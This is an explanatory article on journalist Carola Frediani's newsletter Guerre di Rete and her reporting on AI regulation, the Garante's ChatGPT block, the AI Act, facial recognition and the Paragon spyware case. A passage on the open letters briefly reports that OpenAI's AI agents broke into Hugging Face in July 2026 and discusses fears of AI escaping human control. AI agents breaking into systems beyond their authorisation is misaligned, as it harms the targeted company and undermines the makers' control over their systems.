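# Carola Frediani and Guerre di Rete: Reporting on AI, Surveillance and Security

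## Who Carola Frediani was and how Guerre di Rete worked

Carola Frediani was an Italian journalist and security specialist who wrote about hacking, surveillance and, increasingly in her last years, artificial intelligence. In the summer of 2018 she founded Guerre di Rete ("Network Wars"), a free email newsletter, and in March 2022 she co-founded a non-profit news site of the same name. She died on 3 June 2026, aged 51. For nearly all the time she ran the newsletter, she worked in security rather than journalism, including several years at human rights organisations, and wrote the issues in her spare time.

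### From Totem to Human Rights Watch

Frediani came from Genoa and had a degree in literature. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Farewell to Carola Frediani, pioneer of digital journalism*, she started work in Genoa in 2000 at Totem, the agency of Franco Carlini, one of the first Italian journalists to cover the internet. She apparently stayed almost ten years, according to Personal Democracy's *Carola Frediani*, a short biography from the mid-2010s. In 2010 she co-founded Effecinque, an agency that produced articles, digital products and experiments with social media. She also wrote for L'Espresso, Wired, Corriere della Sera and others, mainly on digital culture, privacy and hacking. From 2015 to 2018 she worked at La Stampa, the Turin daily. Bassani (2026) recounts in *Si è spenta Carola Frediani, voce di riferimento del giornalismo italiano* that she began there with social media and moved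 on to digital rights, computer security and surveillance.

Her books from this period explain much of how she later wrote about AI. *Dentro Anonymous* (2012) was about Anonymous, the loose movement of activists who attacked government and company websites under a shared name. *Deep Web* (2014) covered the parts of the internet that search engines do not index, where dissidents and drug dealers use much the same tools to stay anonymous. In 2015 an intruder published the internal files of Hacking Team, a Milan company that sold states software for breaking into phones and computers, and Frediani wrote *Attacco ai pirati* ("Attack on the pirates") about the company's downfall.

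These subjects are hard to cover for long as purely technical matters. A few activists could embarrass a government, and a government with a modest budget could buy access to a dissident's phone, so who used a tool, and against whom, mattered as much as how it worked. In *The internet as a battlefield* (2026), a tribute from the day of her death, the artist Gianluca Costantini focused on this point, crediting her with presenting the internet to Italians as a political space shaped by economic interests and strategies of control. Tributes tend to be generous, but her public talks support this description. In September 2017, while still at La Stampa, she gave a lecture in Turin already titled "Guerre di Rete". The announcement, Nexa Center for Internet and Society's *Guerre di Rete* (2017), described a history running from Stuxnet, the malware many consider the first digital weapon, to the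 hacking of the US Democrats, with states moving beyond espionage into sabotage and psychological warfare.

Frediani's appearances at Italy's main journalism festival show that she came to AI through surveillance, some years before chatbots made AI fashionable. The list in the International Journalism Festival's *Carola Frediani* starts with small media ventures and Anonymous, then moves to Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance, spyware against journalists and the WikiLeaks affair. AI first comes up with China's plan to lead the field by 2030, its facial recognition and its uses of software for social control. Panels on ChatGPT and on the rival American, Chinese and European approaches to regulation came later.

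In 2018, after eighteen years, she gave up journalism as a profession. She first worked at YNAP, the online fashion retailer, where she taught staff about security. She then joined the global security team at Amnesty International's secretariat and later the information security department of Human Rights Watch. *Ciao Carola* (Basili, 2026) connects these jobs with her writing, saying that for Frediani, cybersecurity meant defending activists, journalists and other exposed people as well as systems and data. Amnesty and Human Rights Watch also campaigned on some of the subjects she covered, including facial recognition and autonomous weapons. This is relevant when reading her issues on those topics, although she worked in security, not advocacy. She also kept publishing books, including *#Cybercrime* (2019) and, in September 2025, a novel, *L'inganno dell'automa* ("The Automaton's Deception").

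### What an issue contained

In a standing notice under the masthead, Frediani told new readers that the newsletter was free and independent, that it had never taken sponsors or advertising, and that she made it in her own time. Anyone who liked it could help by forwarding it. A list of contents followed, then one long lead article and a run of shorter items under labels such as "AI and work" or "Internet and freedom", with links to the original reporting. Frediani used the basic format before the site existed. For example, the 104th issue, *Quel video su Regeni* (2 May 2021), led with a chronology of an anonymous video that smeared Giulio Regeni, the Italian researcher murdered in Egypt, followed by items on social media in India, ransomware and a Bitcoin investigation.

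Frediani's issue of 25 February 2023, *Un anno di guerra cyber* ("A year of cyber war"), shows how she worked. She asked what a year of fighting in Ukraine had taught about cyberattacks. One answer, from a report by the Aspen Institute, an American think tank, was that outside help had been essential to Kyiv's defence. Frediani added that the volunteer group of Western security companies had grown out of an organisation dating from 1995, and that American military cyber teams had been in the country before the invasion. She then turned to a Google report on the Russian side, warned readers that its main conclusion was rather obvious, and focused on details she found more interesting, such as a military intelligence unit that combined espionage, destructive attacks and hacking bought from others.

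Frediani then turned to Italy, where a pro-Russian group called NoName057 had just aimed DDoS attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops responding, at institutions and companies. The story had reached the television news and the front pages. Frediani countered the alarm with findings from the security company Avast that the group succeeded about 40 per cent of the time, and that a fifth of the successes it claimed might not have been its own work. She wrote that if the attacks work through symbolism and psychological pressure, defenders should not react in ways that help the attackers.

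Issues typically had about that mix, with a great deal of other people's reporting and her own judgement in asides that she marked as hers. Much of the material was in English, from the Financial Times, Reuters, research institutes and security companies, so selecting and translating it was a large part of what she offered Italian readers. She was open about the limits of what she passed on. In the same issue she relayed the security researcher Marcus Hutchins's doubts that ChatGPT would do much for cybercriminals, then said there might be authoritative opposing opinions and asked readers to send them in. Before recommending a book on Elon Musk by Fabio Chiusi, she told readers that Chiusi was a friend.

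Sometimes Frediani synthesised the coverage and concluded that nobody yet knew what had happened. In the autumn of 2025, airports in Denmark, Norway and Germany suspended flights after people reported drones nearby, and some Danish officials hinted at Russia. In *Il mistero dei droni sugli aeroporti* ("The mystery of the drones over the airports"), the issue of 5 October 2025, she described the sightings, the closures and the argument over European air defence. The most cautious sources she found were specialist drone websites. According to one, the object over Copenhagen was almost certainly a local company's small aircraft. Another cited Gatwick in 2018, where drone reports stopped hundreds of flights but no clear proof of a drone ever emerged. Frediani concluded that there was not yet enough information to say what people had seen, and told readers it was not their fault if they had not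 understood much.

Guerre di Rete was billed as a weekly, but it came out about once every two weeks. Number 104 went out in May 2021, number 152 in February 2023 and number 195 in November 2024. Over the following eleven months Frediani numbered only seventeen more. That is still a lot of issues of this length for one person to write after work.

### The editorial line and some recurring terms

At the foot of her issues, Frediani printed a description of the project as covering the points where cybersecurity, surveillance, privacy, online censorship, AI, human rights, politics and work meet and collide. The reporting was meant to be thorough, technically precise but clear to everyone, free of the daily news cycle and able to connect one story with another. Basili calls this "slow journalism" and names accuracy, source-checking and originality as its principles. Issues mixed subjects, so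 a reader who came for a data breach would find, a few paragraphs down, an item about voice actors whose clients wanted the right to synthesise their voices.

Several institutions and technologies appear often in her issues. The Garante is Italy's data protection authority, which can order a company to stop processing people's personal data. Copasir is the Italian parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services. The AI Act is the European Union's regulation on AI, which the European Commission proposed in 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024. Its duties depend on how risky a given use of AI is.

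A large language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to produce text; ChatGPT and Claude both run on such models. Facial recognition software identifies a person by comparing an image of their face with a database. Government spyware, which companies sell to states, secretly reads the contents of a target's phone, including messages that are encrypted in transit. A deepfake is a synthetic or altered recording or image that makes a real person appear to say or do something they never did. In the debate about AI, existential risk means the possibility that advanced systems cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

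### Readers, donors and the site

The newsletter had more than 11,000 subscribers in February 2023. On 16 November 2024, in Frediani's *Trump tech policy*, she put the figure at over 14,000; by 16 June 2025, in Frediani's *Perché (il caso) Paragon è persistente*, it was almost 15,000, and in October of that year 15,000. Growth had slowed by then, though she pointed out each time that the real readership was larger, since she also published every issue on the web. (Obituaries give lower totals. The likely reason for one of them is that the project's standing description still said "over 14,000" in October 2025, at the bottom of an issue that said 15,000 at the top.)

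Readers funded Guerre di Rete, which carried no advertising. The first fundraising campaign had brought in more than 500 donors by February 2023. The third opened in late September 2025, and in its monthly round-up, *Il riepilogo del mese* (2025), Guerre di Rete asked readers to pay so that everything would stay free for people who could not afford to contribute. By 5 October several hundred people had given more than 10,000 euros, and Frediani thanked the first 300 as "Editori di Rete", publishers of the Net. The campaign was still short of its first target then, but had passed it by the time of the round-up for October 2025. These are small sums for a project that produced a newsletter, a site, ebooks, live broadcasts and an English edition, and the organising group worked as volunteers.

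The site, GuerrediRete.it, came out of an alliance with Cyber Saiyan, an independent association of cybersecurity professionals. It gave the project room for long articles by other people, which the newsletter could not offer. In October 2025 it published Andrea Daniele Signorelli on whether the AI bubble was about to burst, Chiara Crescenzi on what happens to people's data after they die, and Flavio Pintarelli on how drones have changed battlefield medicine in Ukraine. Frediani recommended such pieces in her newsletter, often with an extract, but their arguments, such as Signorelli's about AI finance, are not evidence of her own views.

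The project also gave away ebooks. *Generazione AI* ("Generation AI") appeared in September 2023, and *Il fronte cyber* ("The Cyber Front") was available by November 2024. The project announced another ebook and a short digital security handbook in later newsletter issues, which are listed on Reletter, a newsletter directory.

In early 2024 Frediani started Digital Conflicts, a fortnightly newsletter in English with a European focus. It never became as regular as the Italian one; Reletter's *DIGITAL CONFLICTS* lists 24 issues. Three of the last five concern Paragon, a spyware company at the centre of an Italian scandal, and the most recent, "Why the Paragon Case Won't Go Away", has nearly the same title as her Italian issue of 16 June 2025. The English edition seems to have been partly a way to bring Italian stories to foreign readers.

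### The project since June 2026

Guerre di Rete announced that Frediani had died after an illness and called her the "soul and lifeblood" of its work. Wired Italia, a magazine she had written for, published a colleague's tribute. The headline, as relayed by the Italian social media server Poliverso, was that she had never gone easy on technology. Later in June, Poliverso also carried a notice headed "Guerre di Rete continua, in memoria di Carola Frediani" (Guerre di Rete continues, in memory of Carola Frediani).

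The site was in a better position to do so than the newsletter because it already had other writers before she died. The newsletter had been hers from the start, including its jokes and its warnings about friends. Guerre di Rete's *Geopolitica tecnologica* (2026), the April round-up, lists five new articles by five writers: Signorelli on language models in war, Marco Boscolo on the companies Google controls, Alberto Cantoni on Chinese humanoid robots, Antonio Piemontese on the weak security of Italian transport, and Cesare Alemanni on the contest to map the seabed. It lists no issues of the newsletter, whereas the October round-up had listed three.

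## GPT-4, Italy's ChatGPT block, the open letters and the AI Act, 2021 to 2024

In mid-March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, the successor to the language model behind ChatGPT, with a technical report that left out almost everything about how the company had built it. The same week, the American newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI, had dismissed the entire ethics and society team in its AI division as part of a cut of 10,000 jobs. Frediani (2023) covered the two stories together in her 18 March issue, *Ciao GPT-4, arrivederci team sull'etica AI* ("Hello GPT-4, goodbye AI ethics team"). She complained that companies were hiding what the public needed to judge them, and repeated the complaint in her writing on AI rules over the following year.

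### Secrecy and inevitability

Frediani distinguished the team Microsoft had dismissed from its Office of Responsible AI, which still existed and wrote the company's rules. The dismissed team had the more practical job of getting the company's stated principles into the design of its products. Platformer gave the example of a memo on Bing Image Creator, which used an OpenAI model to turn text into pictures. The team had found that a request containing only an artist's name and a medium produced images almost impossible to tell from the originals, and warned that the tool could threaten artists' livelihoods.

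OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons for withholding GPT-4's size, the hardware, the amount of computing, the training data and the training method. Frediani noted that the company had described the model's successes in great detail, and she joked about the word "open" in its name. She also quoted Thomas Wolf, co-founder of the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, who thought OpenAI's scientific communication now resembled product press releases.

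Frediani's case for transparency starts with the training data. Ben Schmidt, a critic she quoted at length, pointed out that every academic study of such datasets had found problematic ways in which the data shaped a model's output. People who cannot see the data cannot tell which biases it carries or, as the internet ethicist Irina Raicu added, what is missing from it, so they have little basis for deciding where the model should not be used. Frediani also cited the philosopher Luciano Floridi, whose book on AI ethics she called indispensable. Floridi wrote that a lack of transparency often turns into a lack of control or responsibility, and then into a lack of trustworthiness. Frediani concluded that other ethical judgements depend on transparency.

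This is a good argument that secrecy hinders accountability, but a weaker one that disclosure would produce it, since a company could publish a full list of its training data and still not be accountable to anyone. It also leaves OpenAI's safety reason mostly unanswered. A detailed account of how a model was built helps honest researchers, but it also helps anyone who wants to build a similar model without safeguards. Frediani quoted OpenAI's reason, then reported Schmidt's suspicion that the company also wanted to make it harder for artists to sue by keeping its data hidden, as some had sued Stability AI, the maker of an image generator. Schmidt may well have been right, but the safety concern could still be genuine.

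The second half of the issue was about the race between companies. Within days of GPT-4's release, Google had opened its PaLM model to developers, Anthropic had announced Claude, and Microsoft had presented an AI assistant for Word and Excel. One commentator joked that the companies must have met in secret to pick the date. Frediani replied that there had been no meeting, only an adrenaline-fuelled race to be first. She quoted the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein, who said that any suggestion of slowing down now seemed childish because another company or country would speed up. Klein argued that this fatalism becomes the justification for going faster.

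Frediani went further. She wrote that the dominant ideology in Silicon Valley had for years treated technology as a force of nature that drags the economy, society and politics along behind it. She objected that this view plays down AI's ties to decisions by particular people and organisations, to a labour market and to the consumption of resources. She argued that politics is then left only to repair some of the damage, badly and too late.

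She did not really answer the point Klein described, that a single company may be right to think stopping alone would change little. But her objection still holds, because a race is made up of companies' decisions, such as Microsoft's to cut that particular team and OpenAI's to publish nothing about its data, and a government can change the conditions under which companies make them. Italy's data protection authority tried to do so less than two weeks after the issue came out.

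### The Garante's case against OpenAI

On 31 March 2023 the Garante announced an immediate, provisional limit on OpenAI's processing of Italian users' data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, a company needs a legal basis, such as consent, to use personal data, and must tell people how it uses their data. According to La Voce di New York's *ChatGPT bloccato in Italia raccoglie illecitamente dati personali* (2023), the Garante objected that OpenAI had not informed the people whose data it collected and, above all, that it had no legal basis for gathering and keeping personal data on a massive scale to train its algorithms. ChatGPT had also suffered a data breach on 20 March. L'Indipendente's *Il Garante della Privacy dispone il blocco immediato di ChatGPT in Italia* (2023) lists a further objection, that ChatGPT had no filter to keep out children. OpenAI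 had twenty days to respond.

OpenAI itself cut off access to ChatGPT from Italy on the evening of 31 March and began refunding paying users, as VareseNews' *ChatGPT e privacy* (2023) reported the next day, though people usually call this Italy's ban on ChatGPT.

Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023) set out the authority's terms on 12 April. By the end of the month OpenAI had to publish a notice, readable before registration, explaining how ChatGPT used personal data and the logic behind it. It could no longer justify training on users' data by its contract with them and had to rely on consent or "legitimate interest", a legal basis that lets a company process data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on people's rights. OpenAI had to let anyone, including people who had never used ChatGPT, object to the use of their data and have false statements about themselves corrected, or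 deleted if correction was technically impossible. It had to ask new users their age at once, and by 30 September it had to have a system to verify age and exclude children under 13 and older minors without parental consent. It also had to run an information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the web.

ChatGPT returned at the end of April. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* lists changes including a more visible privacy policy and a new form that let EU citizens refuse to have their data used for training.

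Frediani's issues of 18 March and 20 May came before and after the block. In the second, about three weeks after the service returned, she pointed readers to ChatGPT's new plugins and web browsing but did not mention the Garante, so it is unclear whether she approved of the order. The episode is still useful evidence for her argument about inevitability. In about a month, a national authority with no special powers over AI used a 2016 law to get OpenAI, which had just refused to describe its dataset, to explain publicly how it used personal data. The explanation fell far short of what Schmidt or Raicu wanted, since researchers cannot learn from a privacy notice which texts went into a model.

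The Garante opened its investigation on its own initiative after press reports of the 20 March bug. The investigation ended with Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), and the authority announced a fine of 15 million euros that December. According to Nairametrics' *OpenAI fined 15 million euros for using personal data to train ChatGPT* (2024), its main findings were that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on users' data without first identifying an adequate legal basis and had failed in its duty to inform them.

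OpenAI challenged the decision in court, where the case went to the Rome tribunal's section for personal rights and immigration (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). On 18 March 2026, Judge Damiana Colla annulled the whole decision, including an order to run a public awareness campaign, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). The court had suspended the decision a year earlier.

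The judge ruled only on which regulator had the right to decide the case. Under the GDPR, a company with its main European base in one EU country answers chiefly to that country's regulator for cross-border data processing. By the time of the fine, Ireland's Data Protection Commission had become the lead authority for OpenAI, according to *OpenAI's €15M ChatGPT fine, annulled in 2026*, an online summary of the case. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) cites the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, who stressed that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) described the annulled fine as the only final decision of its kind in Europe. Three years after the block, no Italian court had ruled on whether OpenAI had lawfully trained ChatGPT on people's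 data, and Irish scrutiny of the company was still under way.

### Altman asks for rules

On 16 May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a US Senate subcommittee alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and frequent critic of the industry. In her 20 May issue, *Spie, Telegram e software anticensura* ("Spies, Telegram and anti-censorship software"), Frediani (2023) wrote that news reports risked simplifying the hearing and recommended listening to all three hours. She said she had tried to do so, speeding up the parts where senators were addressing their home audience.

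Altman told the senators that government regulation would be crucial and suggested licences and tests for models above a certain level of capability. A new agency would grant the licences and withdraw them from companies that failed to meet its safety standards. Some senators remarked that it was unusual for the head of a company in a new market to plead for regulation, and they treated him with an affection they had never shown Mark Zuckerberg. Frediani wrote that Altman's strategy was to help write the rules before others could step in.

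Her best evidence was in the details of Altman's plan. His safety standards included tests of whether a model could replicate itself, but no duty to disclose training data and no ban on training with copyrighted works. She credited the Washington Post with noticing these omissions. It was Marcus who told the senators that nobody outside OpenAI knew what GPT-4 had been trained on, and he asked for independent scientists to have access to systems before release. His proposal deals with part of the problem left over from March, because a company can show a model and its data to qualified outsiders without publishing how the model was made.

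Frediani's claim about Altman's motive is harder to establish than her point about the omission. Someone who sincerely feared powerful models might also ask for licences and self-replication tests, and a company can have both a sincere fear and a commercial interest. But anyone can confirm from the testimony that the plan would have addressed the hypothetical dangers of future models while leaving OpenAI free to keep quiet about the data in its existing one.

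Frediani was less suspicious of those who favored open models. After the hearing she quoted arguments for openness from Emad Mostaque, head of Stability AI, and Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist at Meta. She included LeCun's accusation that OpenAI and Google were using talk of danger to protect their commercial interests, but did not mention that Meta and Stability had commercial interests in openness too.

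### The open letters and the fear of losing control

Marcus had also signed what Frediani, in the same issue, called the famous letter for a six-month moratorium. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, had published the letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, in late March 2023. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to develop shared safety rules. Early signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Elon Musk. Critics responded within a day or so. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), two Princeton computer scientists, called the letter misleading and associated it with science fiction.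 They accepted that AI carried risks, but not in the way the letter implied.

At the end of May, the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a much shorter text. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* gives its single sentence, which places the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Hundreds of scientists and public figures signed it, including Altman.

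Frediani's issue of 20 May mentioned the pause letter only to identify Marcus, and it came out before the extinction statement. The clearest record of her position on the whole debate is from the Glocal journalism festival in Varese that November. According to VareseNews' *Intelligenza artificiale* (2023), she described a year of very polarised argument between enormous hype for each new tool, some of it commercial, and "existential" fears of systems so powerful that they could escape human control, a subject that was controversial among researchers themselves. She wanted the debate to open up and move away from the excesses on both sides, including in the media.

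Frediani's position was milder than that of many critics of the letters. She rightly called the fears contested, without calling them false. In Varese she did not claim that they were a trick to distract people from regulation, although her reading of Altman in May had come fairly close to that.

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who organised the letter, gave his account of what it had achieved in The Guardian's *AI-focused tech firms locked in 'race to the bottom', warns MIT professor* (2023). By then it had more than 30,000 signatures. No laboratory had paused, and Tegmark had not expected any to. He blamed this on a "race to the bottom" between companies, but pointed to the political attention that followed the letter, including Senate hearings and a summit on AI safety in Britain. Frediani had made a similar argument about competition in March. Both thought it was driving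 companies to act against the public interest, and both wanted outsiders to have some check on them. They differed over which harms deserved attention, though the alarm had also brought Altman to a Senate hearing where Marcus could ask about training data.

Events since Frediani's death have made loss of control harder to dismiss as media exaggeration. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the company whose co-founder she had quoted on the secrecy around GPT-4. Heads of AI companies have since called for a slowdown, an idea Klein had said sounded childish. The fear Frediani summarised in Varese is that a system will act against its makers' wishes and that they will be unable to stop it. The break-in is a real case of the first but only weak evidence for the second, and it is far short of extinction. Still, a journalist who in 2026 described the worry mainly as one extreme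 of an overheated debate would be underrating it.

Her argument about disclosure has held up better. Outsiders can find out what a company's agents did, and under what instructions, only if the company keeps records and lets somebody see them. Her suspicion of Altman in 2023 is also a reason to examine the details of any slowdown the companies themselves propose, starting with what they would have to reveal.

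### The AI Act

The EU already had a draft law while the Americans were holding hearings. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, as Camera dei deputati's *Il regolamento UE in materia di intelligenza artificiale* records, a year and a half before ChatGPT was released. Brando Benifei, one of the Italian members of the European Parliament who worked on the law, told the Varese audience that it treated AI as high-risk, for example, in health care, in critical infrastructure or where it affected children's cognitive development. Such systems would have to meet requirements on data collection and cybersecurity. Governments were still arguing over which uses to ban outright.

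The AI Act was organised by use, which suited models like GPT-4 badly because one model can serve thousands of uses. In the autumn of 2023, a dispute over these "foundation models" nearly stopped the law from passing. Companies and some diplomats argued that binding rules for them would discourage experiments and leave Europe behind China and the United States. L'Indipendente's *La norma europea sull'intelligenza artificiale inizia a essere in dubbio* (2023) granted the argument some merit but pointed out that two companies stood to gain from it, Mistral, a Paris start-up linked to the former French minister Cédric O, and Aleph Alpha, which the German government openly supported. France, Germany and Italy asked for lighter rules. Negotiators reached a deal late on 8 December, and according to L'Indipendente's *L'Europa trova un accordo sulle norme per IA e riconoscimento facciale* (2023),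 it looked considerably stronger than people had come to expect.

Frediani (2024) returned to the lobbying over the AI Act in *Gelo Mistral* (a pun on the cold mistral wind) on 1 March 2024, two weeks before the Parliament's vote. Mistral had just announced a partnership with Microsoft. She quoted The Economist, which reported that an earlier draft of the Act would have forced Mistral to reveal its "data recipe", and that Cédric O, with President Macron's backing, had organised a Franco-German effort that got the provisions removed. Mistral had argued that Europe needed its own champions and, according to the parliamentary adviser Kai Zenner, had warned that without concessions it would have to work with companies like Microsoft. Zenner was furious, and told Euronews that the company had got everything it asked for and was doing the deal anyway.

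Citing the journalist Luca Bertuzzi, Frediani asked whether Mistral had been talking to Microsoft while presenting itself in Brussels as a European champion. The French government denied knowing of any talks. Frediani had no proof either way, but such agreements take time and the AI Act was still under negotiation in December, so she found it understandable that some politicians felt fooled. The deal did not surprise her much, because Mistral had American investors and its founders had spent years at DeepMind and Meta. Mistral had also presented itself as a champion of open source, but its new top model was closed.

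Microsoft reportedly invested 15 million euros in Mistral, about 3 per cent of what Mistral had already raised, and a stake that small hardly gives Microsoft control. The Economist's account of the law was too strong. Under the final text, providers of general-purpose models, including open-source developers, must publish a summary of the content they used for training. This is much less than the full disclosure researchers wanted in March 2023, but more than Altman offered the Senate. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025.

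The European Parliament approved the Act by a large majority on 13 March 2024, as *Monthly Report 04/2024, No. 1* (2024) noted, and the EU formally adopted it that June. Its duties take effect in stages, and the EU has since postponed some of the later ones. Digital Watch's *EU reaches provisional deal on targeted AI Act changes* gives the new dates for high-risk systems. These dates are part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Parliament adopted in June 2026, according to Verfassungsblog. DLA Piper's *Diritto intelligente* (2026) reported that the transparency duties kept their date of August 2026.

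| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Banned uses, including some facial recognition | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

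On this timetable, companies will have to meet the rules for high-risk systems, the core of the Commission's original design, more than six and a half years after it proposed them.

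## Facial recognition, spyware and AI in war, 2021 to 2026

Italy restricted facial recognition before the EU had a law on AI. In April 2021, the month the Commission proposed the AI Act, the Garante rejected Sari Real Time, a system the Interior Ministry wanted to use to compare the faces of passers-by with a watch list in real time. The authority saw no adequate legal basis for it and objected that the cameras would scan everyone in range, including people at political demonstrations. That December the Italian parliament suspended facial recognition cameras in public places, and it later extended the moratorium to the end of 2025. But police could still use such systems if the Garante approved, and the courts did not need its approval. Police also kept using another version of Sari, which compares a suspect's photograph with those in their files.

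### Faces on the street

In *OpenAI, giù la maschera e verso l'IPO* ("OpenAI, mask off and on to the IPO"), her issue of 2 November, Frediani (2025) described how the American immigration agencies ICE and Customs and Border Protection were using facial recognition. She relied on the technology news site 404 Media, whose reporters had examined videos of agents pointing phones at people's faces in the street. Some of the stops seemed to have little justification beyond the person's skin colour. She wrote that it was unclear which app the agents in the videos were using. ICE reportedly had one called Mobile Fortify, which searches 200 million images and returns a name, a date of birth and any deportation order.

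ICE had also been buying Clearview AI's services for years. Clearview's database holds billions of images, most of which the company collected in bulk from the web. ICE also had an iris scanner for use on the street and a new $5.7 million contract with Zignal Labs, a platform that uses AI to monitor social media. In a brochure marked confidential, which reporters at The Lever found online, Zignal advertised the analysis of more than 8 billion posts a day.

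Frediani wrote that this reminded her of an article in War on the Rocks, an American national security site, about whether Western states would adopt the methods of Israel's campaign in Gaza. She headed the item "From distant battlefields to the street outside your home". Zignal fits that description, since the Israeli army and the Pentagon both use it. The other tools fit it less well, because the iris scanner, as she noted, was originally a way to identify detainees, and Clearview's best-known customers are police forces. Much of what ICE used on the street came from ordinary policing, which is arguably more worrying for Europeans, whose police buy similar tools.

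Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned police from using AI to identify people remotely and in real time in public places, with exceptions. Police may do so to look for missing people or victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find a suspect in a listed serious crime. A court or an independent authority must authorise each use, though in an emergency police can start first and apply within 24 hours.

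Searching recorded footage is legal. The Act treats it as high-risk and requires police to link each search to a specific crime or threat and, in most cases, to seek authorisation within 48 hours. The EU has postponed these requirements to December 2027.

The Act also bans using AI to build face databases by indiscriminately scraping the web, which is how Clearview built its own. The Garante had already fined Clearview 20 million euros in 2022 under the GDPR. The Act's ban on live identification may not cover the kind of phone check Frediani described, in which an officer holds up a phone to someone already stopped, because the ban concerns systems that work without a person's active involvement, typically from a distance.

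Police can use the exceptions for live recognition only in countries that have passed rules allowing them. Italy's AI law of September 2025 gave the government twelve months from its entry into force to write decrees, including on police use, a deadline that fell in October 2026. Unless such rules are in force, Italian police cannot use the exceptions.

The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for defence or national security. Spyware used by intelligence services and AI used by armies, which took up more of Frediani's attention, therefore mostly fall outside it.

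### The Paragon case

The Israeli company Paragon sells governments spyware called Graphite, which gets into phones through flaws in other software. The Italian scandal over Graphite did not depend on AI, but it is the best example of how Frediani handled conflicting claims about surveillance. In her issue of 16 June 2025, she had to compare statements from a parliamentary committee, the intelligence services, their supplier Paragon, two phone and messaging companies and a university laboratory.

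The Paragon case began in late January 2025, when Meta, which owns WhatsApp, warned dozens of users in Europe that someone had targeted them with Paragon's spyware. The targets included Francesco Cancellato, the editor of the news site Fanpage, and activists from Mediterranea Saving Humans, a group that rescues migrants at sea.

On 4 June Copasir reported that Italy's two intelligence agencies, AISI and AISE, had bought Graphite from 2023 onward. They had used it to read encrypted messages on what the committee called an extremely limited number of phones. Their version could not switch on a microphone or camera. Copasir confirmed that the agencies had used it against two of Mediterranea's leading figures, Luca Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia, and found that the agencies had followed the rules.

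Frediani accepted that the surveillance might have followed proper procedure, but questioned whether the operation itself was justified. An earlier government had first authorised surveillance of Casarini in 2019. She thought it at least debatable to spend years intercepting the communications of people who save migrants at sea, and complained that Italian politicians and newspapers showed little interest in the question. She also pointed to a clause in the contract that forbade using Graphite against journalists and human rights activists. According to the committee, the services had targeted the two men for activities potentially connected with irregular immigration, not as activists. The clause protects very few people if a customer can get round it by giving a different reason for targeting the same person.

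The evidence about journalists was more complicated. Days after Copasir cleared the intelligence services in the Cancellato case, Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto laboratory that examines phones for spyware, published its findings on his Fanpage colleague Ciro Pellegrino.

| Who | What they had to go on | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Meta and Apple | Their own tracking of spyware | Someone had targeted Cancellato (Meta, January) and Pellegrino (Apple, April) |
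| Copasir | The agencies' Graphite database and audit log, searched for Cancellato's number | The agencies had not intercepted Cancellato |
| Paragon | A check it had offered to carry out | Italy had refused a way to settle Cancellato's case, so Paragon ended its contracts |
| Citizen Lab | Forensic analysis of the phones | Someone had used Graphite against Pellegrino; no confirmation for Cancellato |

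The findings of Copasir and Citizen Lab do not strictly contradict each other, because the committee had searched for Cancellato's number and the laboratory found traces on Pellegrino's phone. Frediani noted that Copasir's report showed no sign of any check on Pellegrino. She also explained that Citizen Lab's failure to confirm an infection on Cancellato's phone did not clear anyone, because he had an Android phone, on which logs are patchy and the system can overwrite them, whereas Pellegrino had an iPhone.

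Paragon and the Italian state disagreed publicly about the company's proposed check. Paragon told the Israeli newspaper Haaretz on 9 June that the authorities had chosen not to go ahead with it. Copasir denied any refusal to cooperate and offered to declassify the transcript of the company's hearing. But sources at the DIS, the department that coordinates the intelligence services, then said Paragon had offered to analyse the logs either with its own software or by sending its staff to the agencies' premises. The agencies found both options unacceptable. The two sides therefore agreed that Italy had turned down an offer from Paragon. Both had obvious motives, since an intelligence service would want to keep a foreign supplier away from its logs, and a supplier whose product had turned up on journalists' phones would want to blame the customer.

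Frediani ended by adding up the facts "as in primary school". Meta, Apple and Citizen Lab, an independent laboratory, had pointed to attacks on two journalists at the same site, Fanpage, with spyware that Italy's services were known to have. She asked whether all three could be wrong, and whether some foreign state was desperate to spy on Fanpage. She didn't answer, but she seems to have thought both unlikely. Her reasoning makes it very unlikely that all three were mistaken, but it is weaker on who was responsible. Citizen Lab had found an indicator linking Pellegrino's case to that of another, anonymous European journalist, and attributed both to a single Paragon customer, which it did not name.

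In November 2025 Francesco Nicodemo, a communications consultant who had worked for centre-left politicians, disclosed that WhatsApp had sent him a warning too. By the end of that year nobody had publicly shown who had targeted the journalists.

AI can be used later, once someone has the contents of a phone. In October 2025 Frediani pointed readers to a story about a South Carolina police department that was using AI tools to extract and summarise information from suspects' phones. Her only comment was a sarcastic "What could ever go wrong?"

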